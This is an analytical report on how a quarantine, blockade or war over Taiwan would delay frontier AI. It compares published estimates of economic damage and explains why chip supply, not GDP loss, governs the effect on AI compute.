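# Blockade, Limited War and Protracted War over Taiwan: Their Different Effects on AI Progress

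## The kinds of conflict and what frontier AI needs

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the southeast coast of China. The People's Republic of China claims it as its territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty that obliges it to defend the island. American presidents have mostly left open whether the United States would do so, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

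Factories in Taiwan also make most of the processors on which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their AI models. A conflict over the island would therefore affect frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and the work of building their successors. Most of that work happens in the United States, in data centers that already have many chips. The delay to AI could be trivial or last years, depending largely on the kind of conflict. Delay here means how much later AI reaches a given level of computing power or capability than it would have in peacetime.

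### From quarantine to protracted war

A quarantine is the inspection or restriction of ships and aircraft, presented as law enforcement. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study of the Taiwan Strait describes a hypothetical one in which Beijing announces a new customs authority over all shipments to and from Taiwan. Coast guard cutters and militia boats stop selected ships while the navy waits nearby, and aircraft must disclose their cargo or land in China first for inspection.

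A blockade uses armed force to stop the traffic, and international law treats it as an act of war. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, made this distinction in *Report Launch* (2025), a recorded event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Swift added that Beijing, which regards Taiwan as part of China, could call almost any operation a quarantine, however military it looked. The event presented 26 wargames of a blockade set in 2028. In one of them, Chinese forces attack merchant ships offshore while American and Taiwanese warships escort convoys along Japan's southern islands and across the last stretch of open water. After 20 weeks, the convoys have restored Taiwan's electricity and imports, but more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft have been lost.

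Limited war is combat restricted in area, targets and aims. In this report, it means fighting that stays in the western Pacific and lasts weeks or a few months. In the war that Bloomberg Economics describes, China opens with mass missile strikes on Taiwan and possibly on nearby American bases, cuts undersea cables, and fights the US Navy for control of the sea lanes. The analysts think a duration of a few months is plausible, given the intensity of the fighting, the island's small size and limited stocks of munitions, especially on the American side.

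If neither side gives in when those stocks run out, the war becomes protracted, decided over years by production and endurance. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from 2032* (2026) gives a fictional example in which Chinese missile salvos fail to defeat Taiwan and Beijing ends up in a war of attrition it did not plan.

Each of these conflicts can grow out of the one before. A quarantine works only if shipping companies obey it. If Taiwan tells its ships to sail on, or sends its coast guard with them, Beijing has to back down or use force, which would turn the quarantine into a blockade. A blockade may also hurt Taiwan badly without making it surrender. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts for CSIS, and about 60% of the Americans and 69% of the Taiwanese thought that a blockade alone could not achieve unification. If Taiwan held out, China would have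 to choose between invading and accepting failure, perhaps with American warships already trying to break through. American intervention would also be the most likely reason for a short war to become a long one. Bloomberg Economics expects Taiwan's defenses to collapse quickly unless the US intervenes, in which case it expects them to hold out far longer.

Escalation is not automatic. In five CSIS games where the players chose their own level of violence, some teams went to a high level and others found a way out. Experts also disagreed about the purpose of a quarantine. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, 58% of the Americans but only 26% of the Taiwanese thought Beijing would use one to apply pressure while avoiding combat. More of the Taiwanese saw it as a flexible first step that could lead to something worse.

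### Duration, geographic scope and homeland damage

The four labels are convenient, but a real conflict could fall between them. Three variables describe it better. Duration is how long the disruption lasts. Geographic scope is the area that the fighting closes to production and trade. Homeland damage is physical or cyber damage inside the continental United States. Typical combinations look like this:

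| Conflict | Duration | Geographic scope | Homeland damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Weeks to many months, possibly on and off | Waters and airspace around Taiwan | Little or none |
| Blockade | Weeks to months | Taiwan and its approaches, perhaps Japan's southern islands | Little, unless US intervention brings cyberattacks |
| Limited war | Weeks to a few months | Western Pacific | Some cyber damage possible, no physical strikes |
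| Protracted war | Years | Western Pacific, with a growing chance of spread | Cyber damage likely, physical damage possible |

A conflict's length, its geographic spread and the damage to the American homeland can vary independently. A long blockade might leave South Korea and Japan untouched, while a six-week war might close their ports. Even a short war could damage the American homeland early on. In its 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community expected that if the United States intervened, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transportation.

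Published scenarios often fix these variables for convenience. Bloomberg Economics models both its war and its blockade as lasting a year to make the results comparable, although its analysts expect either to end sooner. They also assume that the war stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither country strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. They warn that all of these assumptions could prove wrong in a real war.

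### The path of an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). Its path to a data center has five main stages.

Design comes first. Nvidia's engineers, many of them in California, lay out tens of billions of transistors with American design software and send the finished files to a manufacturer. This stage depends little on Taiwan, but moving a design to another manufacturer's process means redoing much of the physical layout and testing it again.

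The manufacturer is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its fabs, the plants that make chips on silicon wafers, use machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A wafer takes roughly three months to go through the many hundreds of steps, so a fab always holds about three months' worth of unfinished chips. According to Bloomberg Economics figures based on 2024 production capacity, Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC earns 70% of the revenue of all contract chipmakers.

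The 62% is too low for AI, because much of the other 38% belongs to Samsung and Intel, which make few of the leading accelerators. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely mostly on TSMC. The main exception to production in Taiwan is TSMC's site in Arizona, which began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025. Huawei is largely outside this supply chain, because its accelerators now come mostly from fabs in mainland China.

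The third stage, memory, depends far less on Taiwan than processor manufacturing does. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung, mainly in South Korea, and the American company Micron, which has memory plants in Taiwan, Japan and the United States. SK Hynix also relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make the logic layer at the bottom of its HBM4 stacks. A blockade of Taiwan need not affect South Korea's factories, but a war that spread across the region could cut them off.

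The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into a finished accelerator. TSMC's method mounts both on a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Most of the world's capacity for this work is in Taiwan, at TSMC and its local partner ASE, and this dependence can cancel out the benefit of a fab elsewhere. When the Arizona site began making Blackwell chips, they still had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

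Last, contractors mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers and racks with networking, power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron dominate this business, though they do much of the work in Mexico and the United States. Assembly is easier to move than a fab, but it still needs many ordinary chips, for instance to regulate power. Taiwan has 31% of the world's capacity for less-advanced chips, according to Bloomberg Economics, and mainland China has about another 32% of the mature types. A blockade would remove Taiwan's share, and a war could remove close to two thirds of the total because China might also stop exporting its chips.

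The stages are in series, so the one with the least capacity limits output. Suppose plants outside Taiwan could make processors for 20 of every 100 accelerators the world now builds, but could package only 10. The world would then get 10, however much memory South Korea shipped. Supply-chain specialists call a part that limits output in this way a "golden screw". Bloomberg Economics uses the same logic in its war and blockade scenarios, where output in chip-using industries falls in line with chip supply.

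### Researchers, algorithms, electricity and money

AI progress depends on researchers, algorithms and electricity as well as chips. Most researchers working on frontier models live in the United States, with smaller groups in China, Britain and elsewhere. Better algorithms let a company get more capability from the same compute, the computing power available to train, test and run models. Existing algorithms remain usable during a blockade, but a blockade can slow the discovery of new ones because researchers test their ideas on the same chips that train and serve the models. Electricity comes from local grids, so a war in the Pacific doesn't affect the supply unless it causes homeland damage.

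Funding is more exposed, because AI companies pay for chips and data centers with revenue, share sales and debt, all of which depend on investors' confidence. The largest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500 index. Bloomberg Economics warns that, with Taiwan's fabs offline, a market crash and a slump in investment could deepen the losses it has modeled. A conflict could therefore slow data center construction even where the chips had already arrived.

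### How likely each conflict is

Bloomberg Economics considers five paths over the next five years: war, blockade, heightened tension, the status quo and rapprochement. It gives both war and a total blockade a low probability. It thinks heightened tension is the most likely, with low-level clashes or China gradually tightening its control over what moves through the strait.

American intelligence agencies took a similar view in March 2026, when they assessed that China's leadership had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed date for unification. They added that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely difficult, with a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China aimed to have forces capable of winning a war over the island by 2027 (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan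 in 2027*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the Pentagon was describing the military ability China seeks, not an intention to invade. Some China specialists called the March assessment faulty (The Washington Times, 2026), but ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argued that purges of China's top generals and political change in Taiwan made an attack unlikely in 2027 or 2028.

*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) polled 79 former US officials and China specialists in December 2025. Of these, 41% thought the risk of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, and 24% thought it was lower. Only 13% believed that the purges would keep China from using significant force within two years. The older survey, from late 2023, is more useful for distinguishing the scenarios. The experts in that survey thought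 a quarantine was the most likely approach if Beijing wanted to coerce Taiwan, and about 80% thought a violent blockade was likely if it wanted immediate unification.

Forecasts of the risk differ. casens's Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) stood at 10% for 2028 when last archived, in November 2025. A related question, with only 90 forecasters, gave 40% for a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, whose author thought the 22% a bit high and had bet against it. In mid-December 2025 the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance of an invasion, a blockade or an attack on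 the main island in the six months to late May 2026. If that risk stayed constant, the total by 2030 would be only about 8%. Either the Metaculus forecasters expect the risk to rise steeply later in the decade or one of the groups is badly wrong. All of these figures are about a year old, and the high blockade estimate deserves little weight against the low one from Bloomberg Economics.

There is no separate forecast here for a protracted war, which must be less likely than war in general. But a war, once begun, could well become protracted. In the 2023 survey, 71% of the American experts and 51% of the Taiwanese experts thought China would sustain high-intensity fighting for at least a year.

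Events in late 2026 have not clearly changed these odds. In early November China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region without announcing an exercise. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the scale suggested a rehearsal for a blockade and for wider operations in the Pacific (AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, judged it more likely that several separate operations had overlapped. Later that month Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan (The Straits Times, *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan*, 2026). Chinese state media called the talks positive.

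The slower trend may be more informative. *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (Zhang, 2026) found that China halved its military flights near the island in the first half of 2026 while increasing coast guard patrols. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that flights recovered to 294 in November, the most of any month this year but 27% fewer than in November 2025. It also counts 72 coast guard incursions so far in 2026. Two of the latest were law-enforcement patrols in the waters east of Taiwan, the kind of operation a quarantine would need.

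## Published estimates of the economic damage

Estimates of the cost of a Taiwan conflict range from 0.4% to more than 15% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything produced in a year). Most of that spread comes from differences in what the economists measured and which disruptions they included, and they disagree much less about how a conflict would unfold.

### War and blockade in the Bloomberg Economics model

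The most widely quoted figures come from a February 2026 study by Bloomberg Economics, which estimates that a US-China war would reduce world GDP by about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in the first year. The United States would lose 6.6% and China 11%. Japan and South Korea would lose more, 14.7% and 23%, because they are close to the fighting. The 40% loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on what other modern wars did to the economies where they were fought.

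A blockade would cost the world 5.3% of GDP, or about $5.9 trillion on the same GDP base. The losses would be 3.2% in the United States, 8.9% in China and 12.5% in Taiwan. Heightened tension without a major crisis would cost the world 0.2%.

Three channels produce these losses: chip supply, trade and financial markets. For the first, the analysts look at five groups of industries that use chips directly: computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles, and other transport equipment such as aircraft. Together they account for 5.3% of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion. (Value added is what a business contributes beyond the cost of the inputs it buys. Its match with the 5.3% blockade loss is a coincidence.)

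The analysts then cut the output of these industries in line with their chip supply. In a blockade, production falls by 60% for advanced electronics such as smartphones, and by 30% for cars, home appliances and other goods that use older chips. Both numbers are close to Taiwan's share of the relevant chips. In a war, China also stops exporting chips, and factories elsewhere run short of Taiwanese materials and packaging. Output outside China therefore falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in the other industries. China keeps the chips it no longer exports, so its factories face a shortfall of only 30%.

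Lost output in one industry spreads to others. For example, a factory that builds fewer cars buys less steel. The analysts trace these effects with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. By a rough calculation, cutting industries worth 5.3% of the world economy by 30% to 60% directly removes only 1.6% to 3.2% of GDP, so the rest of the blockade loss must come from suppliers, trade and markets.

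To model the effect on trade, the analysts assume that a war stops all trade between the United States and China and reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. In the war scenario, American allies also impose 50% tariffs on China, and China retaliates. In a blockade, the United States and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and the allies' tariffs are 25%. The tariffs represent every kind of economic pressure, including financial sanctions and export bans.

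If a factory cannot build a car for lack of chips, it cannot export that car either. To avoid counting this loss twice, the analysts keep only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry. Adding a trade war or closed ports therefore changes the result very little where the chip shortage is already severe.

The analysts model the financial shock using the VIX, an index of how much volatility investors expect in American shares. They raise it by two standard deviations in a blockade and five in a war, then use a statistical model of the world economy to convert the rise into lost GDP. Five standard deviations is about the size of the jump after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That seems mild for a war between the two largest economies, and the analysts say the real shock could be larger.

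The model also leaves out China's likely ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, which would add to American losses.

### How far output would follow chip supply

Most of the result depends on the chip rule, which could overstate or understate the lost production. Manufacturers can limit the loss by drawing on stocks, redesigning products or saving scarce chips for their most valuable goods. But a product may depend on one particular Taiwanese chip, so losing 30% of all chips could stop much more than 30% of production. Bloomberg Economics calculates that the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world GDP if every chip-dependent industry stopped completely.

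The 2021 chip shortage is the nearest thing to a test of these estimates. European car production fell by around 13%, according to figures in Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022). It fell by nearly 20% in Germany and more than 25% in Italy, so the effects differed even between countries with similar industries. Losing Taiwan's chips would cause a far larger shortage, and the ways manufacturers coped in 2021 might not be enough.

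Governments could also decide who gets the remaining chips. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials were confident that their economies would cope if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. The participants representing Taipei and Washington replied that Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense, so the Americans would get all the chips and Europe none. A proportional rule does not account for this kind of allocation, which matters for AI because most frontier developers are American.

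### What changed between versions

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics published its first estimate, which The Day reprinted as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. It estimated that a war would cost $10 trillion, or 10.2% of world GDP, and that a blockade would cost 5%. The dollar figure for a war has since risen while the percentage has fallen, because the world economy has grown.

The newer version uses trade data for 2022 instead of 2018, and it replaces the World Trade Organization's general model of world trade with estimates of which goods pass through which ports. The assumptions about chips in a war have also changed. In 2024 the analysts cut advanced electronics by 85% because they expected the fighting to reduce South Korean production as well. The cut is now 75% outside China.

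China's estimated loss in a war fell from 16.7% to 11% between the two versions. Much of that drop probably comes from the new assumption that China would keep its own chips at home, though the new trade method may have contributed. The estimated American loss in a war hardly changed, from 6.7% to 6.6%. In a blockade, China's estimated loss stayed at 8.9%, and the American loss went from 3.3% to 3.2%.

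In June 2026 Leonard reported a third set of war figures from Bloomberg Economics. World GDP would fall by more than 8% and Germany's by about 14%, roughly twice the loss in the United States or China, which implies a loss of about 7% for each of those two. The estimate for China has fallen by more than half in two and a half years with no comparable change in the military outlook, so it must depend heavily on modeling choices. The American estimate looks more solid, but all three sets of figures come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that it is right.

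### One year, one region and no damage at home

Bloomberg Economics fixes duration, geographic scope and homeland damage in advance, and assumes that the war and the blockade each last one year. The gap between 9.6% and 5.3% therefore reflects how violent the conflict is and how other countries respond. It does not measure how much more a longer conflict would cost.

One also cannot divide the annual loss by twelve to get the cost of a month, because stocks of chips protect manufacturers at first, and a shutdown continues after a blockade ends if the fabs need time to restart. As a rough formula, chip users lose D + R − S weeks of supply, where D is the length of the blockade, R the time to restart and S the time that stocks last. Suppose a blockade lasts 12 weeks, the fabs need eight weeks to restart and stocks last four. Users then lose 16 weeks of supply, or 31% of a year's supply. If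 stocks last 12 weeks, they lose only eight weeks, or 15%.

The size of those stocks is uncertain. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks and thinks restarting exports could take months if the fabs have stood idle. An unpublished industry study from 2022, discussed below, found that many large American technology companies had enough chips for several months.

Financial losses would begin before production losses, which would probably require a blockade or combat. CSIS's *Scared Strait* describes exercises in which hedge funds, pension funds, banks and multinational companies responded to hypothetical crises. After a collision between a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet, hedge funds might sell within hours, before anyone knew whether the crisis would escalate. Financial distress alone would substantially harm the wider economy only if the crisis lasted a long time. A short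 conflict could therefore cause most of the market shock of a long one but little of the lost production.

The one-year limit also leaves out the later difference between destroying the fabs and blockading them. In the model, Taiwan's chips disappear from the world market for the year in either case, so the first-year loss from the missing chips is the same. Intact fabs could be running again in the second year, when destroyed ones would still be in ruins.

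### Economic activity at risk in a blockade

Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, estimated in December 2022 that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. The analysts assumed that China stopped all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world. They measured the affected activity at the start of the blockade, at an annual rate, and did not predict how long the blockade would last.

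The total has three main parts:

| Part | Amount | How Rhodium Group derived it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with Taiwan | $565 billion | $373 billion of value added that other countries sell to Taiwan, plus $192 billion that Taiwan sells to them |
| Revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips | $1.6 trillion | Each industry's annual revenue multiplied by the share of its chips that TSMC makes |
| Other countries' trade with China | $270 billion | Trade that would stop if credit for it became as scarce as in the 2008 financial crisis |

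These add up to about $2.4 trillion. The first part leaves out electronics and motor vehicles because the second already covers them. The second part uses a proportional rule similar to Bloomberg Economics'. For example, TSMC made 70% of the world's smartphone chipsets by some estimates, so a corresponding share of smartphone revenue would be at risk. The third part does not depend on sanctions, because banks would probably lend less to Chinese customers in a crisis anyway. Banks provide $6.5 to $8 trillion a year in short-term credit for goods in transit, which supports as much as a third of world trade.

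Rhodium Group calls its total a floor because it leaves out sanctions, military escalation and the knock-on effects on companies that need equipment containing Taiwanese chips. The analysts thought the knock-on effects alone would probably add trillions. The total also excludes the likely sale of Chinese securities by foreign investors, who held more than $1 trillion of bonds and shares in mainland China.

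Most of the $2.4 trillion is revenue, which includes the cost of parts and materials as well as value added, so the total does not measure lost GDP. Some of the activity at risk may also survive, as companies find other suppliers or buyers. The figure is an annual rate, so a three-month blockade would expose only about a quarter of it, not counting any delay in restarting. The total could therefore overstate the loss from a short blockade even if it undercounts the activity exposed.

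Exposure and lost GDP are often conflated. Taipei Times (2026) reported that a German Marshall Fund study of a failed Chinese attack cites $2–3 trillion from Rhodium and $10 trillion from Bloomberg side by side as economic losses. Rhodium's figure is exposure to a blockade and Bloomberg's is lost GDP in a war, but a reader could easily take them for competing estimates of the same loss.

In June 2023, Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council filled one of the gaps by estimating the global cost of full G7 sanctions on China at $3 trillion, according to Magnier's *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war*. Adding this to the earlier total could count some trade with China twice.

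### The loss of Taiwan's chips alone

In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned a confidential study from the consulting firm McKinsey. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (Mickle, 2026) made its contents public in February 2026. McKinsey estimated that if companies could no longer get chips from Taiwan, US output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. It also estimated that about $10 trillion of the world's GDP depended on the island in some way.

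An 11% fall is more than three times the American loss in the Bloomberg Economics blockade scenario, although both studies model the loss of all of Taiwan's chips. The consultants may have assumed that more production would stop for lack of a single part, or that the shortage would last longer. Without the full method, it is hard to say which. Some caution is also warranted because the association's members stood to gain from the subsidies for American fabs that Congress was then considering. But the study was for the companies themselves, and Mickle found that most of them placed few new orders with American plants even after reading it. The 11% is best treated as a high estimate that outsiders cannot check.

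### A year of severe war

RAND's *War with China* (2016), by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, starts from the effects on trade and estimates that a severe war lasting a year would reduce American GDP by 5–10% and China's by 25–35%. In this scenario, the fighting stays in East Asia and is not nuclear, and China's only attacks on the American homeland are cyberattacks.

The calculation for the United States is short enough to repeat. Trade between the two countries was $562 billion in 2013. Past wars cut trade between enemies by 80% at once on average, and by 96% or more in the two world wars, so the authors assumed a 90% drop. That removes about $506 billion of trade, or roughly 3% of American GDP. They then applied a published estimate that each percentage point of trade relative to GDP changes income per person by 1.97%:

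GDP loss ≈ 1.97 × 3% ≈ 6%

Lower consumer spending takes away up to another 3%, though this partly overlaps with the trade loss. China's trade loss would be much larger. Besides losing the American market, it would lose 80% of its trade with the region and half of its trade with the world, because most of its shipping would have to cross a war zone. The same method gives a fall of about 30% for China.

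The 1.97 multiplier is the weakest step. It comes from research on whether countries that trade more are richer, a relationship that builds up over decades. A halt in trade within weeks could do more harm than the multiplier implies, because factories have no time to adapt, or less, because the country keeps its machines and skills.

RAND also left out the disruption of Asian supply chains, which the authors thought could make China's losses substantially worse. Its calculation does not account for Taiwan's chips separately. RAND's range of 5–10% for the United States includes the 6.6% from Bloomberg Economics, but RAND's losses come from lost trade with China, while Bloomberg's come mostly from missing chips. A war would cause both losses, so the overlap is not evidence that the true figure is near 6.6%, and the true figure might well be higher.

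The range also excludes damage to infrastructure. The study cites outside estimates that a series of large cyberattacks on the United States would cost $70 billion to $900 billion, or 0.4% to 5% of US GDP at the time. The upper figure is as large as the low estimate for all the other effects of the war. No other study here gives even a rough estimate of homeland damage.

Losses of this size would not necessarily end the war. Germany kept fighting through a 29% fall in GDP in the First World War, as the paper notes, and Germany and Japan did not surrender in the Second World War until their GDP had fallen by 64% and 52%, respectively.

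### Closed sea lanes

Two newer models put less weight on chips. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) estimates that simultaneously closing the Strait of Malacca, the Korea Strait and the corridor between Taiwan and the Philippine island of Luzon would cost about 0.4% of world GDP, compared with about 2.8% for closing the Strait of Hormuz.

Their model follows the trade in parts and materials among 50 industries in each of 87 economies. A closed passage keeps a tenth of its normal traffic. Some ships take a longer route, and buyers who lose a supplier turn to others they can still reach, but part of the lost trade is never recovered. The shortages then spread from one industry to the next. The closure disrupts only sea trade, so Taiwan's chips, which leave the island by air, still reach their customers.

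That assumption accounts for much of the gap between 0.4% and the 5.3% that Bloomberg Economics estimates for a blockade. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Veetil and Vemmarath do not model Taiwan as sealed off and leave out finished consumer goods, sanctions and market panic. Still, a thirteenfold difference suggests that the chips matter far more to the world economy than the shipping lanes do. The cost of a blockade therefore depends heavily on whether China stops cargo planes as well as ships. Even if the planes kept flying, Taiwan's fabs would still need fuel and materials that arrive by sea.

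Trade worth $2.45 trillion passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, more than a fifth of all seaborne trade. China's share is nearly $1.3 trillion, according to a CSIS study described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to the economic damage because much of the cargo could take another route at a higher price. Moving goods overland from Guangzhou in southern China to Tianjin in the north, for instance, costs about three times as much as shipping them.

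*Second Order Impacts of Aggression Toward Taiwan* (Beardsley, Park and Wei, 2024) varies the world's response as well as China's action. Three of its six scenarios are blockades, met with little reaction, American economic measures alone, or measures by many countries. Two are quarantines and one is a regional war. The paper focuses on poorer countries and uses a statistical model in which a shock to one economy spreads to its trading partners. Moldova, Belarus and some of their neighbors could lose 4.5–9% of GDP in a blockade, while Chile, the worst-hit country in Latin America, would lose 1.7%. In the least developed African countries, the severe effects would come in the medium to long run, so first-year estimates would miss much of the damage.

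### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main results and the duration each assumes. Only RAND and Bloomberg Economics estimate the GDP lost in a war of a stated length, and both chose one year.

| Source | Scenario | Duration | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | US-China war confined to the Asia-Pacific | One year | GDP loss | World 9.6% ($10.6 trillion), US 6.6%, China 11% |
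| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Full air and sea blockade | One year | GDP loss | World 5.3%, US 3.2%, China 8.9%, Taiwan 12.5% |
| Bloomberg Economics, June 2026, in Leonard | US-China war | First year | GDP loss | World over 8%, US and China roughly 7% each |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade that stops all of Taiwan's trade | None set; annual rate at the start | Activity at risk | At least $2.4 trillion |
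| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022, in Mickle | Loss of all chips from Taiwan | Not public | Loss of output | US 11%, China 16% |
| RAND, 2016 | Severe regional war | One year | GDP loss | US 5–10%, China 25–35% |
| Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026 | Three East Asian sea passages closed, air freight unaffected | None set; short run | Lost production as a share of GDP | World 0.4% |

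## Why lost GDP is a poor measure of lost AI progress

In the estimates above, a regional war costs almost twice as much GDP as a blockade, and a blockade costs far more than closed sea lanes. The harm to AI need not follow the same order, because frontier AI depends on a few products that make up a tiny part of GDP, and on a stock of chips that GDP leaves out. A conflict could cause a deep recession but barely slow AI, or stop the supply of new AI chips while much of the economy carried on.

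### What GDP counts and leaves out

Much of the output lost in a war would be ordinary goods, such as phones and cars, that don't help train AI models. In the Bloomberg Economics study, Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales and that smartphone sales worldwide could fall by as much as 80%. Up to 1.9 million cars from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen would be at risk in a year.

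The parts of an AI accelerator are a much smaller business. According to the research group Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. That year's supply of high-bandwidth memory was worth about $32 billion, or 0.03% of world GDP. Without it, production of leading accelerators would have almost stopped, but the direct loss, even including the unsold accelerators, would have been a fraction of 1% of world GDP.

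Spending on imported AI hardware also adds little to measured US GDP. If a US company spends $1 million on imported servers, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, estimates the combined effect. In late 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized US growth before subtracting imports and only 0.14 points after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

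This accounting also explains much of a disagreement among economists. Gizmodo quotes Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, as saying that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. James Knightley of the bank ING calculates that technology investment made up about half of US growth in the year to mid-2026, before subtracting imports. The periods and categories differ, but the figure before subtracting imports is the more useful one for judging how many chips reached American data centers.

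GDP also measures what a country produces in a year, not what it owns. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion. If an attack destroyed it, GDP would fall only by the value of the services it stopped selling, and rebuilding it would count as new output.

Finally, world GDP gives a lot of weight to places with little frontier AI. In Bloomberg's war scenario, the European Union loses 10.9% of GDP and India 8%, both more than the 6.6% in the United States. Yet 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States, so a chip shock could badly damage the Chinese economy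 while affecting frontier AI much less. South Korea is an exception, because halting its memory plants would affect AI far more than their share of world GDP suggests.

### A war and a blockade that remove the same chips

In Bloomberg's scenarios, a war costs 9.6% of world GDP and a blockade 5.3%, but both remove Taiwan's 62% share of the most advanced logic chips. The rest of the war's damage comes mainly from lost Chinese chip exports, disrupted ports, a complete halt to US-China trade and a larger financial shock.

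Some of the war's additional economic damage would affect AI too. Advanced electronics production outside China falls somewhat further in the war than in the blockade, and disruption at Korean ports could delay memory shipments. But nearly all leading accelerators depend on Taiwan, so the war would cut off few that the blockade would not. AI would probably lose a similar number of chips in the first year of either conflict.

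The large difference comes later and depends on how soon production returns. Suppose, leaving growth aside for now, that the world makes 100 accelerators a quarter and 90 of them need Taiwan. The restart times below are only illustrative.

| Conflict | Accelerators lost in the first year | Accelerators lost in total |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month war; intact plants restart two quarters later | 270 | 270 |
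| Year-long blockade; intact plants restart one quarter later | 360 | 450 |
| War that destroys the plants; replacing them takes four years | 360 | 1,440 |

The destructive war reduces the supply of accelerators by more than three times as much as the blockade does, while the short war reduces it by less. Someone with only Bloomberg's one-year figures would assign both wars a loss of 9.6% of GDP and wrongly conclude that the short war, too, was worse for AI than the blockade.

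### Why AI could suffer less than GDP

AI companies can outbid most other buyers of chips. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) gives the example of an Nvidia accelerator that sells for $40,000, of which about $10,000 goes to suppliers. Nvidia could pay those suppliers twice as much and still keep half the price, while the maker of a cheap phone doesn't have the margin to absorb such an increase.

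This is already happening with memory chips, as a shortage cuts phone and PC shipments while AI keeps growing. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports estimates from the market research firm IDC that AI customers have secured about half of the world's memory production capacity. IDC expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% this year and smartphone shipments to fall 14%. Shipments of phones under $200 could drop from 533 million in 2025 to roughly 180 million in 2027. PC shipments fell more than 20% in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the compute in AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

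The memory shortage is an imperfect guide to a blockade because AI demand caused the shortage and total supply did not collapse. Outbidding also works only if other buyers have something that AI companies can use. Phone and PC makers used most of the advanced processors in 2025, but less than a tenth of the high-bandwidth memory and packaging. If a blockade cut off Taiwan's packaging plants, AI companies would have almost nobody to outbid. The room to outbid others for processors is shrinking too. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a projection by chip research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accelerators could take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

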